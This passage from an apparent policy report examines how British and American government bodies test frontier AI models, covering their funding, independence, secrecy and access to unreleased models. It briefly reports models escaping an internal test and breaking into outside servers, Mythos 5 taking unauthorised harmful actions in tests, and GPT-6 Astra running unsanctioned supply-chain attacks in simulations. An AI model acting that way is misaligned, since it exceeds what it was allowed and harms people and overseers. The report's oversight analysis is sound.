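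Such agreements are useful while both sides want them, because they settle practical matters in advance and testers don't have to renegotiate for each new model. But the business committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, reports of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The institute's access to new models broke down for 17 days in autumn 2026, after the White House made a request to the companies.

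### From "Safety" to "Security"

DSIT's *Performance report* explained that the institute's new name reflected a focus on "the risks AI poses to national security". The February 2025 change removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit but kept cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

There is a good practical case for the narrower remit. The institute is small, and only a government can easily combine AI engineers with classified knowledge about weapons. Britain already has regulators for discrimination and data protection. Dropping free speech from its remit probably also kept the institute out of political fights about censorship. A few months later, the US commerce secretary criticised AI safety work over censorship.

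The case against it is that those regulators lack the institute's engineers and its early access to models. If a new model gave worse advice to people with foreign names, the institute might have it for weeks before release and never look for the problem, while the equality regulator might look only after people had complained. The 2026 reorganisation makes this gap more awkward. The Cabinet Office is now in charge of both spreading AI across the civil service, where biased answers could affect people's dealings with the state, and a team of expert testers whose remit excludes bias.

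The institute's research has remained wider than its name suggests. It published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, a question about public debate as much as security. It also still covers the risk that people might lose control of AI. The November letter, for example, dealt with the possibility that AI could build more capable AI without human involvement.

### Can it be independent inside government?

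Critics doubt that the institute can be independent, because it works for a government that wants AI companies to invest and so has a reason not to embarrass them. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in The House magazine, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

DSIT has a conflict of interest. In 2025–26 it employed the people who tested models while it set up a Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million to support British AI, and announced five AI Growth Zones to attract data centres. It also planned to buy shares in AI start-ups in 2026–27. If one of those start-ups built a dangerous model, the institute would have to report on a company that the government partly owned.

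At times the same person did both jobs. When Leung stepped back, Narayan thanked her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. Leung may have kept the two roles properly separate, but outsiders cannot check.

The move to the Cabinet Office has not removed the conflict between testing AI and promoting it. In 2023 ministers separated the people who tested models from those who promoted AI in public services. The July 2026 changes put AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the institute under one department again. The teams remain separate but answer to the same minister and senior official.

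Ministers could get a convenient result without interfering with a test, by choosing what the institute studies, deciding how much money it has, or delaying publication. They have already changed what it studies, removing bias and free speech from its topics in 2025. They did so openly and gave a reason, which is better than quiet pressure, but the change shows that the institute does not control its own agenda.

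DSIT's annual report described two parts of the department as "functionally independent": the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific questions, and the Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises on regulatory reform. It did not describe the institute this way.

A second worry is that the institute will come to see AI risks the way AI companies do. It needs their permission to test unreleased models and hires their former staff, and its own staff may hope to work for them later. Even an honest official in that position could soften a sentence in a report or postpone an awkward question.

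Movement between government and AI companies has already caused trouble at another public body, the research funder ARIA. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, published in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The institute's senior staff have similar expertise and contacts, and the same companies would like to hire them.

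Defenders of the present arrangement usually say that it brings the institute talent, access and influence. The institute has attracted talented staff, and hiring from AI companies is hard to avoid when few other employers train people to work on frontier models. But it is not clear that staff need to work inside a government department. The government expects the AI Biosecurity Lab to attract similar people as an independent non-profit, and says the lab, like the institute, will have enough autonomy to move quickly.

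The argument from access is somewhat stronger. A government can pass laws and offer classified expertise, so companies have more reason to cooperate with it than with a university. However, the interruption in autumn 2026 showed that a more powerful government can outweigh the British one.

The best argument for keeping the institute close to ministers is influence, since few outside groups could hope for a response as quick as the one to De Zoete and Burnikell's letter of 29 November 2026. The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to senior MPs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also had it made public, called for an international agreement on human control of AI and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

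The letter is also some evidence of independence, since a body that existed to reassure investors would be unlikely to have written it. It is not a severe test, though, because the warning supported a policy the Prime Minister wanted to announce, and he asked for its publication. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed ministers, such as that a model already in use across the civil service was unsafe.

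Moving the institute out of government would solve only part of the problem. The AI Biosecurity Lab will be legally independent of ministers, but up to two-thirds of its launch funding will come from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as credits and services. That may be acceptable for a lab that develops vaccines, but it would be a serious weakness in a body that tests the two companies' models. Public funding at least keeps the institute from depending on them in that way.

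It might be more effective to make a smaller change and give the institute a status like that of the Government Office for Science, which sits inside a department and briefs ministers but is functionally independent of the department. A published rule would state who decides what the institute tests and when it reports. The institute would have no power over companies, and ministers would still set its budget, but they would have to overrule the institute publicly to stop a test or withhold a result.

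## How is the US centre organised and funded?

The US centre is a unit of about 30 people inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Congress allows it up to $10 million a year. It formally answers to NIST's director and, above him, the Commerce Secretary, but two White House officials have helped run it since about April 2026. In June the administration told it to stop publishing assessments of AI models, and the centre has had no permanent director since July.

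Like the UK institute, the US centre has no legislation establishing it. Congress has never formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, so a president or commerce secretary can reorganise it without congressional approval.

### A testing team inside a measurement agency

NIST calibrates instruments, keeps official time, runs a national database of software flaws, and supplies reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment. Companies follow its guidance on subjects such as cybersecurity largely because they respect the agency. NIST does not regulate them and cannot fine them for ignoring its advice.

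That background suits the centre's work, because other laboratories need to be able to repeat a model test and NIST has long experience of writing methods they can follow. But the centre is closer to a regulator than it looks. In its 2025 statement on the reorganisation, the Commerce Department said the centre would work regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. In 2026 the department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, reports that the centre seems to have run its own tests days before the withdrawal, but found little sign that they influenced the decision. Even so, a company might now hesitate before showing the centre a model's worst behaviour.

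The centre needs more than NIST's tradition provides. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that an adequate centre would need its own high-security computing facilities and more specialist staff.

The centre also lacks authority. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, contrasts AI testing with the work of the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards.

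### From the Biden order to "super intelligence"

The centre's mandate goes back to President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. According to the background wiki EA Crux Project, President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The institute and its voluntary relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic survived.

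The reorganisation of June 2025 removed "safety" from the centre's name and added the duties about foreign competition described earlier. It also required the centre to develop tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Observers expected the centre to shift from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it kept testing models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (Fortune, 2026).

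In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration added a more political task, telling the centre to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and, where appropriate, to publish the results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quoted this passage in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In contrast, Britain had dropped freedom of speech from its institute's remit in February 2025.

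The renaming in autumn 2026 made less difference. On its website, NIST still calls the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI.

### Money and staff

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 financial year. According to Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending, lawmakers told the agency to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million on expanding its AI work through the centre. The centre therefore has no guaranteed minimum, and its maximum is about half of one per cent of NIST's budget.

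The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems. Transformer reports that the loan covers two years, which brings the centre's funding for 2026 to about $15 million.

Comparisons with the UK institute's budget differ depending on whether they count the loan. ABC News puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. Transformer, which counts the loan, says the UK institute has almost six times as much as the centre. The gap will widen when the UK institute starts spending the extra money it received in October.

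The figure of roughly 30 staff comes from Gold, in *'It feels like early COVID'*, a CNN report from August 2026. If each of them costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, they would use $7.5 million of the appropriation, leaving $2.5 million for computing, contractors, new tasks and secure rooms. That would buy a lot of automated cyber tests but few laboratory trials of uplift.

With so few staff, each departure matters. In July, Transformer cited Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning OpenAI's models, as an example of the centre's strong technical staff and called him its head of AI safety. By late August, Gold described him as its former senior technical adviser.

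The House spending bill for 2027 would cut funding for NIST's research programmes by $119 million, to $725 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The centre's own share might not be cut, but NIST would find it harder to give the centre extra money.

### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress put forward three plans in 2026 to write the centre into law. Each would authorise funding, or set an amount that Congress may spend, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

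| Proposal | Funding for the centre | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act | $10 million | Puts the centre into law |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Puts the centre into law, moves it out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department, and has it license outside auditors |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Puts the centre into law within NIST and gives it a place in White House discussions of AI policy |

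The first plan's figure comes from ARI, an advocacy group led by former congressman Brad Carson, and would have kept the centre at about its present size. The second plan is far more ambitious, but it included limits on state AI laws that most Democrats opposed. Transformer reported in July that this dispute had left the plan with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

The third bill advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to House rules, which held the bill to a ceiling set by the Appropriations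 Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would let the centre's director send assessments directly to the National Security Council, and would require that the director be included whenever the White House convenes agencies to discuss AI policy. The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the Vice President. The centre has a team of 30, so this could make a real difference to recruitment. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too.

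The bill would keep testing voluntary and deny the centre any regulatory or enforcement authority. Governments could not use information that a company shared with the centre to regulate that company's related activities, and the centre could not publish the information without consent. These protections would make cooperation less risky for companies but limit what the centre could tell the public.

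Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish, but the law would expire after five years. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Who ran the centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but dropped him after four days. Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department picked someone else, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Transformer reported that the White House had him removed, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

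His replacement, Chris Fall, was a safer choice for the administration. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and was already advising the deputy commerce secretary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The arrangement became public only in October, when The Information reported it and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story.

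On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The announcement disappeared from its website within days. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign. The White House also told the centre, which NIST was advertising as industry's main contact in government, to stop communicating with the public and to stay away from meetings between agencies.

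Trump signed the order on 2 June. It assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought this duplicated the centre's work. A week later the press reported that the centre had to stop publishing its assessments.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director about three weeks after he became director of NIST. He now runs both the centre and NIST, which has a budget more than 100 times as large.

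The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November. The job is probably hard to fill. A candidate needs enough technical standing to attract researchers, and many people with that background have worked for an AI company. Burns's removal suggests a past job at Anthropic, at least, can count against them.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government. The Information then reported a plan to move three senior officials, about a tenth of the centre's staff, to the White House, where they would work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

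By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials quoted by ABC News. The centre is still formally part of NIST.

### The halt to public model reports

The June instruction from Cairncross and other officials applied to public reports on how particular models had performed. The centre could still test models and share results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, described the instruction as a pause while agencies put Trump's order into effect.

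The centre still publishes guidance documents and benchmarks, including the November draft on measuring uplift. At least one model assessment also appeared after June. In July, NIST published a preliminary study in which the UK institute and the US centre assessed how well Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, could carry out cyberattacks. ABC News therefore overstated the halt when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

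Gizmodo linked the halt to growing worry that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. This worry is a good reason to withhold a working attack or a way around a model's safeguards, but a weak one for withholding whole reports.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its reports help American researchers and warn businesses against using insecure Chinese models. He also wanted the centre and the National Security Agency to work together.

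On 13 August, Khanna wrote to Lutnick, asking him to justify by 1 September the removal of Burns and Fall, the deletion of the announcement and the halt to reports. He also cited reporting that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. If so, the centre had stopped publishing on a subject that Trump's Action Plan had assigned to it.

All the assessments cited in the two letters are of Chinese models. The centre has also tested American models before their release, but neither the senator nor the congressman pointed to a public report on one. If the White House lifted the halt, the public might still learn more about DeepSeek than about the American systems that far more people use.

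### Does being close to the White House help?

Critics of the new reporting lines worry that officials could alter or play down the centre's findings to suit AI companies. ABC News quotes Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who hopes that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts can carry out policy in the public interest. There is evidence of political control over who leads the centre, which meetings it attends and what it publishes, but no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result.

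Supporters of the move say it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The case for more attention is reasonable. When cabinet members, White House aides and business leaders fought over whether to block Anthropic's models, the centre's experts had only a minor part in the discussion. An expert who works near the people making such a decision is more likely to be heard. The British institute's letter to the Prime Minister is one example of such influence.

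However, the White House was already helping to run the centre during the dispute over Anthropic's models. If The Information has the date right, Kratsios and Cairncross joined the centre's management in about April. Over the next three months, the White House had the centre's announcement deleted, shut it out of meetings and stopped its reports, and the centre had little say in the dispute. Joint management alone did not bring the centre much influence, though it may gain more once its officials move to the White House.

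The argument about money is weaker because Congress controls the centre's funding. The proposals for $20 million and $100 million a year both came from members of Congress. A president can ask for a bigger budget, and Trump's support might win over some Republicans. But lawmakers in either party could be less willing to fund a testing body they see as part of the President's political staff.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or Defense Department, according to Transformer. They worry that Commerce's main job, promoting economic growth, could conflict with safety testing. The Energy Department also has national security expertise and supercomputers. A move there might reduce the pressure to please business, but it would do little about pressure from the White House, since the President also chooses the Energy Secretary.

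A more useful protection would be to make the director responsible for deciding what to publish and hard to dismiss for those decisions. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do only the first, by letting the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", subject to the companies' right to keep their information private. It sets no fixed term and no limit on the reasons for dismissal, so a director who published an unwelcome report could lose the job as quickly as Burns did.

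## How does the classified US testing programme work, and who can check it?

In June 2026 the White House set up a second testing programme, separate from the US centre. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads it. The government asks AI companies to let it examine their most capable models for hacking ability before release, and companies take part voluntarily. The tests are classified, the government has refused to publish the rules, and the order behind the programme gives nobody outside the executive branch a right to check how officials apply them.

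### What the order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the following procedure:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
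2. They set a threshold, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it early.
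5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Thirty days is much longer than the week or less that the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still comply with the order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the programme.

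This part of the order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies nevertheless cannot opt out of the NSA's judgement about which models are covered, and under the order the NSA does not need a company's consent to label a model as covered. In practice, though, the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model that the company has not shared, so a company that does not share its model can probably avoid the label until release.

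The order leaves much of the rest undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners and no procedure for a model that the government considers too dangerous to release. A developer that disagrees with the NSA cannot appeal, and the order does not provide for any reports to Congress.

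Even the sentence about the NSA director is unclear. It leaves "such a determination" to the director just after mentioning both the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers. Most readers think this means the director decides which models are covered, but Senator Budd's office, in its letter, took it to mean that the director decides when developers may see the assessments. On either reading, a company could learn that its model is covered without learning how the model scored.

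### How the White House put it into practice

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a stronger tool than a voluntary request, an export-control directive that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline worldwide. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The department let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), from a lawsuit over the programme, recounts these events and adds that OpenAI agreed in the same month to limit its new models to government-vetted partners.

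The government was using trusted partners well before it had finished the rules for choosing them. A company that had watched Anthropic lose two products in an afternoon might have felt it had little choice but to accept a voluntary review. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had warned that the scheme could "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen these early users themselves. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was voluntary. Both statements can be accurate, because approving customers is different from approving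 a release. But the difference may not matter much to a company that wants to sell a model to a particular hospital or bank.

On 3 August an official said the framework for the reviews had been "complete by the deadline" but would not describe its contents (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The next day the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

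Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people briefed on those meetings. By their account, the government keeps a covered model in a high-security environment for the 30 days and logs every use of it. Even the company's employees have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. This is a serious gap because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for these models than for models kept on a company's servers. The administration has a commercial reason to exempt them, because National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants the rest of the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Many of the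 strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to give them to the NSA before release.

The NSA wants more access than the order provides. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," but did not say which companies were taking part (Defense One, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency also has uses for the models beyond testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

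### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed freedom-of-information requests on 7 August for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, which the same order had set up as a clearinghouse for software flaws. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department.

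Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) sought the programme's rules, which it called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", but not the classified benchmark or its threshold. The group had some reason to think the rules could be released, because a White House official had suggested to Axios in August that they were unclassified, while adding that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A week after the suit began, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also called for publication, Gold (2026) reported in Semafor (*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

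After the suit, the government sent 132 pages of records by mid-September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and the government agreed to produce documents. On 30 October, however, it declined to hand over the important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

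The government's refusal came with an index of the 30 records it was withholding, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index. One record is the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order from May, which the government offered as its record of the programme's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

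The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds. That exemption covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August. Either the official was wrong, or somebody later classified all or part of the document. The government also relied on an exemption that protects internal deliberation and communications with the president. The protection for deliberation is a better reason to withhold a draft than to withhold finished rules, but the protection for presidential communications can extend to final documents.

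The case for withholding the 28 messages is stronger. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes, and companies might stop sharing such lists if they expected the press to publish them.

The earliest message in the index is dated 25 June, three weeks before CNBC's report, and the latest 17 September. The government was therefore clearing customers by name throughout the summer, which largely supports what CNBC's sources said.

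As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. A judge can read the withheld pages in private and order the government to release some of them. The court would decide whether the public may see the rules, not whether the NSA's tests are any good.

### Should one official set the threshold and apply it?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the order should not have the NSA director both set the standard for covered models and judge which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

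Mistakes are likely with borderline models. If a model solves 45 of 100 benchmark tasks and the threshold is 50%, the formula given earlier puts the margin of error at about 10 percentage points, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 55%. Testers could also raise the score by allowing more tokens, as AISI's cyber tests showed. An official who controls both the threshold and the token budget can put many models above or below the threshold, perhaps without meaning to.

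The NSA's interests make this worse, because it wants access to every model and also helps decide which models companies should hand over. It therefore has a reason to set the threshold low. Under the order, access should come with protections covering use and confidentiality, but outsiders cannot see what those protections are.

The present arrangement has some merit. Few organisations know as much about hacking as the NSA, and a threshold written by people without that knowledge could be worse than one written by an interested party. The director must also consult several other officials. Regulators often apply rules they wrote themselves, and the label leads only to a request for access, not a ban.

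But regulators usually publish their rules, and companies can challenge their decisions in court. Consultation is also a weak check, because the director can ignore CISA's advice. After the events of June, a company could reasonably worry that a request for access might turn into an order. Liu's objection is therefore a good one, mainly because the programme is secret. If the threshold and the test conditions were public, or if a second team with security clearance reran the borderline cases, it would matter less that one official did both jobs. Liu proposes using government-funded research centres as the second team and concedes that this would take time and money.

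Congress's intelligence committees and the NSA's inspector general could already look into the programme without authorisation under the order. The committees can ask for classified briefings. But neither body has to report to the public, and they may not have the engineers to tell whether a test was sound.

### Which parts could the government publish?

The best argument for secrecy is that it protects the test tasks. A realistic hacking test may contain an unfixed software flaw, or a working method for exploiting one, and publishing it would help attackers. Published tasks can also end up in models' training data, which makes the scores unreliable.

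This is a good reason to keep the tasks and answers secret, but not everything else. The UK institute has said how many steps one of its cyber ranges contains, how long a human expert would need and how many tokens it allowed, without giving away the solution. OpenAI has also published a detailed account of an actual attack, in which its models escaped from an internal test in July and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August OpenAI had released a 37-page technical report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis.

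Developers could avoid this review by holding a model just below a published threshold, but that is a weaker argument against publishing it, because they can already avoid the review by declining to take part.

| Part of the programme | Cost of publishing it | What the government could release |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | High: could help attackers and spoil the tests | The number of tasks and the skills they cover |
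| Threshold | Fairly low without the tasks | A description in words of what a covered model can do |
| Framework | Low, as several companies have seen it | The text, with any classified passages removed |
| Test results | High if they describe a working attack, otherwise low after release | The score, margin of error and token budget |
| Names of trusted partners | Moderate: attackers could target them, and customer lists are confidential | The number of partners in each industry |
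| Criteria for trusted partners | Very low | All of them |
| Legal authority | Very low | A short statement |

Published criteria for trusted partners would be especially useful. A bank that gets a model a month early can fix its software before attackers have the same tool, while a rival bank has to wait. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's page on the case, Allen (2026) argues that this administration has a record of playing companies off against one another and should not have the public's blind trust. Publishing the criteria would not prevent favouritism, but a company left off the list could show that it met them. Liu wants NIST to write the criteria in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

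Publishing the names of reviewed models after their release would also have little downside. When a company releases a new model, the public cannot tell whether the NSA tested it and found no serious problem, tested it and raised concerns, or never tested it.

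## Must companies let governments test their models?

In Britain and the United States, companies share unreleased models with government testers by agreement and can legally refuse. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses. But the Act mainly covers models already on the market, whereas the UK institute has tested many models before release.

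### What companies have agreed to share

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, when Axios reported that the centre had also renegotiated the two older agreements. The UK institute can test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

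A willing company can share a great deal with government researchers. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given them models at several stages of development, versions that the public could not use, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers looked for ways around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

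The company also decides how long testers can use a model, so the UK institute could not have required more than the few days it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A company that declines in Britain faces no penalty, and the institute has to wait for the public version of the model.

American companies risk more by refusing. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department's directive against Anthropic's models, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the directive, so fear of similar treatment was probably not its only reason for agreeing.

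Governments can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. They can download the model, run it on their own computers and take as long as they like. They can also remove its safeguards, retrain it or study its internal activity, and the developer never sees the test tasks. In some ways this is better access than the institutes get by agreement, although governments may still lack the developer's own test results and details of the training data.

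The drawback is that everyone else can download the model on the same day as the government. The American pre-release review does not solve this because it excludes open models such as those Meta and Nvidia are developing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

### How Britain lost access in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences and was available only to vetted users (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release described the model's hacking abilities as the strongest of any model Anthropic had released.

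Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before the launch but gave access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before releasing a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access, so the refusal is well established.

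The institute could still use Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but only after the launch and with filters that block many hacking requests.

The timing was awkward because the institute had just found a serious problem in the previous model, Mythos 5. In the July tests described earlier, where AI agents acted against real people and organisations, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic then ran its own simulations. According to Ticong, severely harmful actions occurred in roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 and about 30% with Mythos 5.1. The institute had no chance to check that improvement before the release. Anthropic did have an outside tester, METR, but its findings were about a different risk from attacks on people's computers. They supported the company's view that the model added little risk by speeding up AI research.

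Anthropic gave little explanation for leaving the institute out. It said in its announcement only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access. But Mythos 5 had also been limited to American organisations, and the UK institute had tested it anyway. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests after the July incident, which may be part of the reason.

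A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, says that Politico relied on two unnamed people, one a senior US official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

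*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official who spoke to Politico described it as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If the policy was already in force in August, that would explain Anthropic's decision. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) confirms that the institute tested OpenAI's model before its release on 3 September. Either US agencies had finished reviewing Astra by then, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

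### Which models did Britain miss?

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the press has named as withheld, and that refusal is well established. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but this second refusal is unproven. The article connected the White House request with three models launched on 22 September, one from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Neither company had confirmed withholding them, and a request to hold back new models does not show that a company held back a particular one.

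| Model | Release in 2026 | Did the UK institute test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, vetted users only | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed |
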